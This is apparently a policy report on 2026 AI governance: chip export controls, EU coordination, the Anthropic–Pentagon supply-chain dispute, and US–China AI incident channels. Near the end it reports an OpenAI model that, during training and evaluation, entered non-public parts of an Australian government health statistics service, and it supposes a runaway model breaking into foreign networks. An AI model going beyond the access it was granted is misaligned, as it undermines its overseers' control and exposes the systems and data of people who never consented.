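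The case for controls on advanced chips for China is stronger because the chips have direct military uses, but the fees weaken it. If a government calls a chip a threat to its essential security and then permits the sale in return for a quarter of the price, others may question whether the restriction was ever about security.

Even a successful WTO challenge would have come too late for Anthropic's customers, because disputes usually take more than a year and the order lasted 18 days. The losing government usually has to change the measure but not compensate for harm already done. An unpublished request, like the one concerning the British institute, is even harder to challenge at the WTO because the complainant must first prove what the government asked for.

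### Who controls exports inside the EU

The EU also divides responsibility for trade and security, with trade policy belonging to the Union and national security to its members. In two German cases in 1995, the EU's Court of Justice held that controls on dual-use exports are part of trade policy even when their purpose is security. The EU therefore has a common regulation and control list, but national authorities decide on licences, and a member state can add its own controls for reasons of public security.

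ASML applies to the Dutch government, not the European Commission, for permission to export a machine. The Netherlands, Spain, Germany and Lithuania have also adopted national export control lists covering technologies such as chips and quantum computing. National control allows a country with specialist knowledge to act quickly while Russia holds up decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement. It also lets Washington press one government at a time. American officials have pressed the Netherlands over ASML's machines and sought controls on components from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf.

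Calcara and Meyers argue that Europe has leverage but struggles to use it collectively. American chip companies depend on ASML's machines and benefit from German lenses and research at Imec in Belgium. If EU governments decided together when to restrict such exports, Washington would have more reason to consult them before acting. The Commission similarly warned in 2024 that without a common voice, individual states were exposed to "geopolitical pressures".

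*Trump II and Digital Governance* (Velliet, 2026), a paper from the French institute IFRI, lists export controls among the tools that the Trump administration has used or threatened to use to weaken European digital regulation. This gives EU members another reason for unity. They make their digital rules together, so it would be odd for each to face the retaliation alone.

Governments still have reasons to resist. They disagree about how serious a threat China is, and a common policy might be only as strict as the most reluctant member would accept. Some of the evidence for licensing decisions comes from intelligence that states do not want to share with 26 others. Calcara and Meyers also quote member states saying that the Commission "has no role to play" in export controls, though the news report they cite was about arms exports, where national control is much better established than for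 dual-use goods. Europe's leverage would also be hard to use, because ASML would lose sales if it withheld machines, and countries that rely on the United States for defence would hesitate to provoke it.

The MATCH Act, a proposed American law, would press allies to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment for China or face American restrictions. The proposal gave EU governments a reason to act together. After trade ministers met on 30 November, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said his colleagues now saw ASML's position as a European problem. France's trade minister warned that the EU would respond if the law hurt European companies.

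The ministers showed the kind of unity that Calcara and Meyers recommend when they agreed to oppose controls imposed from Washington, but they did not announce which machines Europe itself would refuse to sell to China. Until they do, American supporters of the law can argue that the only way to get controls is to impose them.

### A transatlantic forum anchored in trade

The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI that would settle disputes over export controls before they cause wider damage. The group would be set up under a planned cybersecurity agreement, which the EU and the United States promised to pursue in their 2025 trade deal, reached at Turnberry, Scotland. The agreement would provide for mutual recognition, meaning that each side would accept the other's product tests so that companies need not repeat them.

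The trade deal gives the EU something to bargain with. The EU is supposed to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under the deal (Euronews, 2026), and it has an obvious interest in linking those purchases to continued access. The Commission can also negotiate on trade for all 27 countries. But the working group would depend on a mutual recognition agreement. Officials who certify products handle mutual recognition, and they have no authority over an export order based on classified information. The two sides had also committed only to pursuing the agreement, so its text did not yet exist.

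Earlier cooperation has had mixed results. The EU and the United States set up a Trade and Technology Council in 2021, with a working group on AI. The council still existed when the Biden administration placed six EU countries under stricter chip rules. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the two sides coordinated their controls closely and drew up a common list of goods to keep from the Russian arms industry. They agreed on the opponent and the purpose in that case, but they do not fully agree on China. A new forum cannot create that agreement, though its officials could at least warn each other of new controls.

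The working group's membership is also a problem. The German Marshall Fund itself argues that no export control regime for frontier AI will be credible without countries such as Japan and South Korea, but a transatlantic body would include neither. Calcara and Meyers prefer a club that also includes Taiwan, but consider it unrealistic in the short term. They suggest starting with joint planning for security risks and with cooperation on older types of chips, where European and American commercial interests are closer.

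### The company heads' coalition

According to the German Marshall Fund, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind jointly called at the G7's working lunch for a US-led coalition that would set binding safety rules for frontier AI. The coalition would also organise access to advanced models, keep chips from adversaries, and cooperate on cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. Reuters reported that the lunch included discussions of regulation and infrastructure but did not mention a joint appeal, so the details of the appeal are less certain than the meeting itself.

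Like Belfield's plan, the coalition would reward countries that followed its rules with access to the technology. It would also benefit the companies that proposed it, which would gain approved foreign customers while chip restrictions held back their Chinese competitors. That does not make the idea wrong, but governments should want someone other than the companies subject to the rules to write them.

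American leadership is the harder problem, because the United States itself cut off access in June. A coalition would protect allies only if its rules also bound Washington, and the administration has accepted no such limit. It moved towards firmer rules at home in October, when its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Abroad, the non-binding San Francisco Declaration of November comes closest to the coalition the executives described. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU governments had objected beforehand to the declaration's vague definitions and to the risk to their freedom to regulate.

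Allies could ask for an exception to American export rules for their cyber defence agencies, which would be narrower than either forum. The rules already let companies ship many controlled goods to close partners without individual licences. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for named agencies in allied countries, so that a future order against foreign users would not automatically shut them out. This would give the agencies trusted partner access without a treaty or a new forum. The department could revoke the exception, but it would have to do so openly.

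## Companies that serve both armies and markets

An export exception for allied cyber agencies would bind only the US government. The agencies would still buy their tools from companies that sell the same models to the public and to armed forces, and a decision about one of these customers can affect the others. Companies connect the security and economic sides through shared models and data centres, contract terms, money and lobbying.

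### How one supplier connects the two sides

A developer usually trains a large model once and then sells it to many kinds of customers. Anthropic builds restrictions into its Claude models to stop them from doing certain tasks. According to a court opinion summarised in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), these restrictions had more than once blocked work that government users wanted. A decision about how to build a model can therefore affect soldiers even if no defence forum has discussed it.

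Data centres can also serve both commercial and military customers. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's commercial cloud. The company found that the ministry had been using storage in the Netherlands, so a data centre in an EU country was serving a foreign military without any decision by the EU or NATO.

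Microsoft could act because its terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Contracts let a company set limits that governments have not agreed among themselves, but a government with enough bargaining power can rewrite those terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the contract the company reached in February with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" but rules out domestic surveillance of Americans. It also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control, though the Pentagon writes that policy itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording gives a date for the directive on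 testing such weapons but doesn't clearly tie the contract to the current rules on human control.

Military sales may be a small part of a large developer's revenue, but a defence ministry can influence far more business than it pays for, because its rules about what contractors may use also reach their subcontractors. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, but the company says that losing the Pentagon's approval has cost it billions.

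Companies also lobby on security and economic policy at the same time. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral and the aircraft maker Airbus, asked the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. Both firms have defence customers, though the letter concerned civilian rules. The EU later delayed the duties for high-risk uses, but many others had also asked for this, so the letter may not have been decisive. In the United States, OpenAI expected to join a Pentagon working group of AI developers, cloud companies and officials. A company that attends both such a group and the G7's lunch for executives can stress security at one and competitiveness at the other, and officials who attend only one may never hear both arguments.

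The table covers six suppliers, with dates taken from the companies' or governments' own announcements. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported the May announcement, which opened the Pentagon's classified networks to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and five others. The Seoul commitments are voluntary safety promises that developers made at a 2024 AI summit.

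| Company | Defence customers | Main civilian regulators | International forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pentagon (28 February 2026); NATO (17 November 2026) | European Commission, under the AI Act | Seoul commitments (May 2024); G7 lunch (June 2026) |
| Anthropic | Pentagon, which said it had stopped using Claude (5 October 2026) | European Commission, under the AI Act; US Commerce Department (order of 12 June 2026) | Seoul commitments (May 2024); G7 lunch (June 2026) |
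| Microsoft | Pentagon (1 May 2026) | European Commission, under the AI Act and competition law | Seoul commitments (May 2024) |
| Google | Pentagon (1 May 2026); NATO (November 2025) | European Commission, under the AI Act and competition law | Seoul commitments (May 2024); G7 lunch (June 2026) |
| Palantir | Pentagon; NATO (April 2025); UK Ministry of Defence (September 2025) | National data protection authorities | NATO, as a supplier |
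| Mistral | French armed forces (January 2026) | European Commission, under the AI Act; French data protection authority | Seoul commitments (May 2024) |

The European Commission supervises models from five of the six companies, but it has little information about how defence customers use those models because the AI Act excludes military uses.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

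The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, according to a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In July the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the company a $200 million contract. By September the Pentagon was insisting that it be allowed "all lawful uses". In January 2026 a strategy memorandum extended this demand to all contracts, ordering officials to add an "any lawful use" clause within 180 days (Rosen 2026, *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*).

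Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company said that current models were too unreliable to use in weapons without human control and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon held that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Anthropic's managers are unelected, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. But existing law leaves gaps on both surveillance and autonomous weapons, so requiring operations to be lawful was a weaker limit than it sounded.

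Shortly before the talks collapsed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed making Anthropic supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. On 27 February he announced instead that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude. OpenAI reached its agreement the same day, though it told the government that it opposed the designation and wanted all developers to be offered the same terms.

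Formal notices followed on 4 March under two procurement laws. Governments had previously reserved the supply-chain risk label for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei. The Pentagon also demanded that contractors certify they did not use Claude, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one of them on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The evidence included an internal Pentagon memorandum that listed the company's contacts with the press as a reason for raising its risk level, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin also found that Anthropic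 had no hidden access to models it had installed in national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also noted the government's continuing talks with the company about using Mythos for sensitive work, which are hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but they held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Both rulings can stand because they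 concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for the Pentagon, while other federal agencies can still use Claude.

The Washington ruling could affect civilian regulation. A company might train a model to refuse certain requests about weapons to meet its duties under the EU's AI Act. If motive is irrelevant, the Pentagon could still treat that refusal as a supply chain risk. The court did not consider such a case, and a company could avoid the conflict by building a separate military version. But Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor.

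Removing Claude took the Pentagon more than seven months. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, including all the work on Palantir's Maven (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that the model was embedded in Maven. On 5 October the Pentagon said, in reply to the BBC's questions, that it had stopped using Claude (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Some of the BBC's sources were anonymous, but Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy, since the appeals court had not yet ruled.

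The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael again called the company a supply chain risk on television. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic says it kept. Michael may have meant the company's ordinary terms of service, or an earlier policy it had since offered to relax.

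### What it meant for allied users

Rosen warned in March that NATO and Five Eyes governments might have Claude in shared systems without knowing whether they could keep it, who would pay to remove it or how long they had. The British defence ministry was exposed because it got Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir. Some allies also share intelligence with the United States through Maven, so when the Pentagon changes Maven's models, it may also change the tools those allies rely on.

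Anthropic read the law more narrowly than Hegseth did, arguing that a designation could cover only work on Pentagon contracts. Microsoft's lawyers also concluded that their company could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon (ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Even under this reading, a German company making parts for American aircraft would have had to keep Claude out of that work. It might have found it cheaper to drop the model than to prove which employees used it for what.

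Neither Anthropic's restrictions nor OpenAI's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. The most public argument of 2026 about limits on military AI therefore did little to protect people in allied countries from surveillance, although the limits on autonomous weapons could help them too. Allied governments took almost no part in the argument. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe's AI Blind Spot* (2026) attributes this partly to a wish not to weaken the alliance further when Washington was demanding higher defence spending and had threatened to leave NATO. An ally that wanted to object also had no obvious forum, because the dispute was over a contract between an American company and the US government.

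### Changing suppliers in Europe

Some European governments have responded by looking for European suppliers. The domestic intelligence services of France and Germany are moving away from Palantir. After the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, France's service, the DGSI, judged that no French product was ready and turned to Palantir in 2016. It extended the contract by three years in December 2025, so the move will probably be slow.

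Police and intelligence services that stop using Palantir protect themselves from an American order to cut off the software, and they may reassure citizens who distrust the company. Switching doesn't settle what the services may do with the data. In 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that laws in two German states gave the police too much freedom to analyse data automatically. Police in Hesse, one of the two states, used Palantir, but the court objected to the powers in the law, so a European program with the same functions would face the same limits.

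In February 2025 Helsing and Mistral agreed to build AI models for defence together. Helsing supplies drones and military software, and Mistral has the staff to train large models. Their alliance gives European armed forces a supplier that does not have to accept the Pentagon's contract clause and would not automatically be covered by an order like the one of June 2026.

European ownership only partly removes the dependence, however. Mistral trains its models on chips from the American company Nvidia and has American investors, although the Dutch company ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025. Mistral also sells to businesses and consumers, so its decisions about civilian customers could affect military ones, or the reverse, as happened with Anthropic. The French government would have the most influence over it. A German commander might reasonably prefer this to depending on Washington,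 but Polish or Estonian officials may trust the United States more than France.

The Pentagon's experience suggests that changing suppliers is hard even for the world's richest armed forces. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove. European forces that switch would also risk giving up stronger models and would need new connections to allies who stay on Maven. Ariga compares this dependence to that of countries that fly F-35 fighters, which rely on software and data that the United States controls. Working closely with American forces requires compatible systems, which often follow American updates.

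Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic, because any developer can fall behind. Having several suppliers reduces that risk but also makes it harder for each company to insist on limits, because a competitor can take over the work, as OpenAI did in February.

### Separating the military business from the rest

Governments could also keep the same suppliers and divide the companies internally. The table rates five ways of doing this.

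| Remedy | Shared models and data centres | Contract terms | Money | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate government version of a model | Partly closes | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Separate infrastructure | Closes for data centres, not for models | Leaves terms in place but makes them harder to enforce | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Security-cleared company staff | Leaves open | Helps the company enforce them | Leaves open | Leaves open, and may worsen it |
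| Ownership rules | Leaves open | Partly closes | Partly closes | Partly closes |
| Disclosure of military work | Leaves open | Makes them visible | Makes it visible | Makes it easier to detect |

A separate government version lets a company remove civilian restrictions or add military knowledge without changing its public product. But the company normally builds both versions from the same trained model, so both can have the same hidden flaw or tendency to refuse requests. Government versions can also be less useful. One American official told DefenseScoop that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents or connect the AI tools to an inbox. Most of that difference came from the surrounding software, which a government could improve if it accepted the security risk.

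Separate infrastructure protects a military service from failures in the commercial cloud and from some orders aimed at it. Google agreed in November 2025 to supply a NATO centre in Poland with a cloud with no connection to outside networks. Separation also makes it harder for the supplier to see how its customer uses a model, so an army that wants full control of its servers is at odds with a company that wants to enforce limits. OpenAI insisted on running its own safety systems in the cloud so that it could check whether the Pentagon was respecting the contract.

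OpenAI also plans to involve engineers and safety researchers with security clearances in the Pentagon's use of its models. They could notice a violation that outsiders would miss, although secrecy laws might prevent them from telling their managers everything. They would also learn what the armed forces want to buy next, which is valuable to a company that lobbies for contracts. Allies gain little from this arrangement unless some of their own people hold clearances too.

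The United States makes some foreign-owned defence companies, such as Britain's BAE Systems, run their classified work through an American subsidiary whose board includes approved American citizens. An AI developer could put its military work in a similar subsidiary with its own accounts, managers and contract terms, and governments could forbid the subsidiary from passing information to the parent's lobbyists. Threats to the subsidiary's sales would then have less influence on the parent's decisions about its public product. The two companies would remain connected, because the parent would still want the subsidiary's profits and the subsidiary would still need the parent's models.

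Disclosure would help regulators see when a company's military customers might be influencing its civilian positions, though it wouldn't separate the company's military and civilian business. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for releasing no meaningful information about the limits in its AI contracts. OpenAI has published only part of its agreement. Companies may hesitate to disclose more after the Pentagon counted Anthropic's dealings with the press against it. A legal duty to disclose that applied to every supplier would make it harder to punish one for speaking. It could cover customers, permitted uses and the value of each contract while leaving out operational details.

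Ownership rules and disclosure would do the most to limit lobbying and financial pressure, while separate infrastructure would best protect against a shutdown. Even all five measures together would leave governments and markets dependent on a few developers' trained models, because training a second model from scratch could cost more than most defence ministries can afford.

### Whether to separate the research

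A stricter approach would separate civilian and military AI research itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give reasons for this, although their proposal is narrower. They argue that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, so governments that see a military use for new research may restrict its publication or limit researchers' travel. A university laboratory that takes defence money could come under classification rules that end its work with foreign colleagues. Scientists may also have their methods used in weapons without their consent.

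Defenders of shared development reply that armies could not afford frontier AI by themselves. Commercial customers pay for most of the training, and soldiers can use improvements soon after everyone else. Ariga reports that the Pentagon, under its 2026 strategy, aims to put new frontier models into operational use within 30 days of public release. A military laboratory working alone would probably take far longer and might produce a weaker model. Rosen notes that Chinese state-affiliated commentators have also cited the Anthropic dispute as evidence that combining civilian and military development gives China an advantage, although they had an obvious reason to interpret it that way.

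Getting a model quickly helps only if the model works. In the same strategy, the Pentagon accepts that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model may not do quite what its users intend. A civilian user can usually correct a bad answer, but a commander who acts on one may kill people. A ministry can still benefit from shared research if it spends months testing a commercial model before using it.

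In 2018, after protests by employees, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's system, and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, so one company's voluntary refusal could not keep commercial AI out of military work. Google removed the weapons restriction in February 2025, and by May 2026 it was one of the eight companies on the classified networks. A rule that bound every supplier might last longer, but governments would have to impose it on an industry whose models their own armed forces want.

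## Talks with China, where an economic channel carries security business

Even if the United States and its allies imposed rules on every company that supplies their armed forces, those rules would not apply to Chinese developers. Reducing some risks also requires China's cooperation. If a Chinese company lost control of a model that then broke into American networks, the Pentagon might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack, and the people best able to correct the mistake would be in China. NATO, Five Eyes and Pax Silica all exclude China. In 2026 the United States raised these problems through officials who were already negotiating with Beijing about tariffs and farm goods.

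### The talks of 2024

The Biden administration had relied on diplomats and national security staff. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. An official from China's foreign ministry co-chaired them with one official each from the US State Department and the National Security Council, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The US Commerce Department and China's economic planning agency took part, but the Chinese foreign ministry listed no defence ministry among the participants. China used the meeting to protest against American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

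In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain with humans, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. The agreement covered only that decision, not how armies could use AI in conventional war.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

By the time Presidents Trump and Xi took up AI, their economic officials were in regular contact. In December 2025, Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's economic talks with the United States, held a video call with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) reported that they discussed how to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on trade.

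AI became part of the economic talks at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would start talking and create a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most capable models. He said the United States could have this conversation because it was ahead. Bessent was describing future work, although the Greek outlet Insider.gr reported that the two governments had already signed a protocol. China's commerce ministry dates the first dialogue to September.

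That dialogue took place during trade and investment talks in New York on 20 September. The session lasted about eight hours and included a private conversation between Bessent and He, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. The United States proposed that each government notify the other of national security incidents involving AI. Four days later, the Chinese ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

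Trump and Xi approved the plan at their Washington summit that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a separate communication channel for incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also covered lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal. Trump wanted to limit the cooperation. He told reporters that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

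On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list those subjects.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether their conversation was the exchange they had promised for that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that officials would hold the next AI dialogue on 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultations. Neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue took place.

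### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the American account on television the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

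China's account is more general. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi had also said in September that AI must always stay under human control, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported, so the phrase is not evidence of a new military commitment.

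The two accounts are compatible. Xi may have accepted the military point in private, or Bessent may have inferred it from a broader remark. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included the agreement in a written statement after the talks, so the public cannot check which happened.

Even as Bessent describes it, the commitment could mean several things. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of target, whereas "major military actions" might cover only the order to begin an operation. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve the whole operation at once. If a single approval is enough, an officer who spent a minute approving a list of 200 targets compiled by software would meet the requirement for human involvement.

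Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He said China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents, which would add to the pressure. Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

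The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower but easier to understand, because few people in either country can order a nuclear strike. Trump and Xi will have a chance to put something similar in writing. On the day they met in Shenzhen, they and Russian President Vladimir Putin released a declaration promising talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

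### Who handled which subject

By November, largely the same officials were handling a country's AI security and its trade, which different ministries might have handled earlier in the year.

| Subject | American officials | Chinese officials | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about AI incidents | Treasury, Trade Representative | Vice Premier He, commerce ministry | AI dialogue within the trade consultations |
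| Humans in military decisions | President; Treasury announced it | President | Shenzhen meeting |
| Tariffs and farm goods | Treasury, Trade Representative | Vice Premier He, commerce ministry | Trade consultations and the new Board of Trade |
| Chip controls | Treasury, National Security Council, Commerce | Commerce ministry | Outside the AI talks; Washington acted alone |
| Encounters between ships and aircraft | Armed forces | Armed forces | Military talks |

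Bessent leads US relations with China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's commerce ministry both announced the AI dialogue and threatened to retaliate against the chip rule.

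The two countries' armed forces continued to meet separately. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Neither side appears to have announced any discussion of AI at those meetings. Finance officials were describing limits on military AI while officers met to discuss avoiding accidental clashes.

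The split by subject held despite this overlap. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, Greer said after the New York talks that American export controls had not been on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. Leaving them out served as an unwritten limit on scope, so the United States could ask for warnings without offering chips in return, and China could agree to give them without accepting the controls.

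But China may not consider the subjects separate. It raised American restrictions during the Geneva talks, and in November its commerce ministry said the proposed chip limits went against understandings between the two presidents, according to Jornal do Comércio's *China ameaça retaliar se EUA restringirem acesso remoto a chips de IA* (2026).

The Treasury's two roles also make the separation hard to trust. A useful warning about a Chinese model might reveal which chips the developer used and where it got them. The Treasury could use those details to write the next export control, which gives China a reason to leave them out. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). These would be safer for both sides, but they may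 omit the details that matter in an emergency.

### Whether trade officials should handle alerts

The economic channel's main advantage was that it already worked. The September talks were the eighth round of consultations, and both presidents had told their negotiators to continue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency, and their trade officials already had one. Bessent and He could also take a proposal straight to their presidents, who approved the incident channel within a week of the New York meeting.

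A military channel might not have been more reliable. China cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Both sides have more immediate reasons to continue economic talks, because companies and farmers lose money when those talks stop.

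But those reasons could also lead a government to use safety cooperation as leverage in trade talks, a form of issue linkage. A government that wanted lower tariffs might delay technical meetings on AI or give less informative warnings until tariffs were cut. There is no public evidence that either government has done this. Still, trade negotiators normally make concessions only in exchange for others, and a warning about a runaway model is most useful if it arrives immediately and without conditions.

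The economic channel may also lack security expertise. Reports of the New York talks name Bessent, Greer, He and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang, but no defence official, though specialists may have attended without being named. Finance officials can pass on a warning, but they would need help from military or intelligence staff to judge whether an intrusion was an accident, a crime or the start of an attack. That help is likely to be delayed if those staff are not already part of the arrangement.

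A trade dispute could also stop the talks. The November chip rule partly tested the channel. The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day before the Shenzhen meeting, but the presidents met anyway. Officials then held farm trade talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* noted that Trump was meanwhile threatening China and other economies with new tariffs of up to 20%.

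The continued meetings are encouraging, but both governments had strong reasons to avoid a break that month. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needed to stop the spiral of export controls and saw Trump as its best option, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it lapses and tariffs rise sharply, the economic officials may have less reason to meet.

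The governments could reduce this danger by separating the alerts from the dialogue. Trade officials could keep negotiating what the two countries should report, while a permanently staffed office sent and received the alerts whether or not the negotiations continued. Washington and Moscow have had a direct line for crises since 1963, and they kept it through long periods when they agreed on little else.

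### What would happen after an incident

EconoTimes reported in mid-November that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what the other side should do after receiving an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) had reported that the threshold for notices and their form were unclear when the White House announced the channel in September.

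Bessent's descriptions leave unclear which incidents the mechanism covers. In September he said it was for national security incidents, which could include a criminal group's attack with a stolen model. In November he described each government notifying the other of a serious incident involving its own models. That wording better fits a laboratory accident, and it might exclude an attack using a model from a third country.

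An incident that OpenAI disclosed shows how much the wording matters. In June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the United States would have had to decide whether an intrusion without known harm was serious enough to report. It would also have needed OpenAI to tell it quickly, so the channel depends on what each country requires its companies to disclose at home.

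The government receiving the warning would have to decide whether to believe it. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. They could agree in advance on basic steps such as confirming receipt, naming a technical contact and saying whether the model was still running. They could also practise with simulated incidents to check whether a message reached someone able to act on it.

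Other countries are not part of these arrangements. If a Chinese model entered the same Australian service, China might warn the United States, but Australia would have to rely on the United States to pass the warning on.
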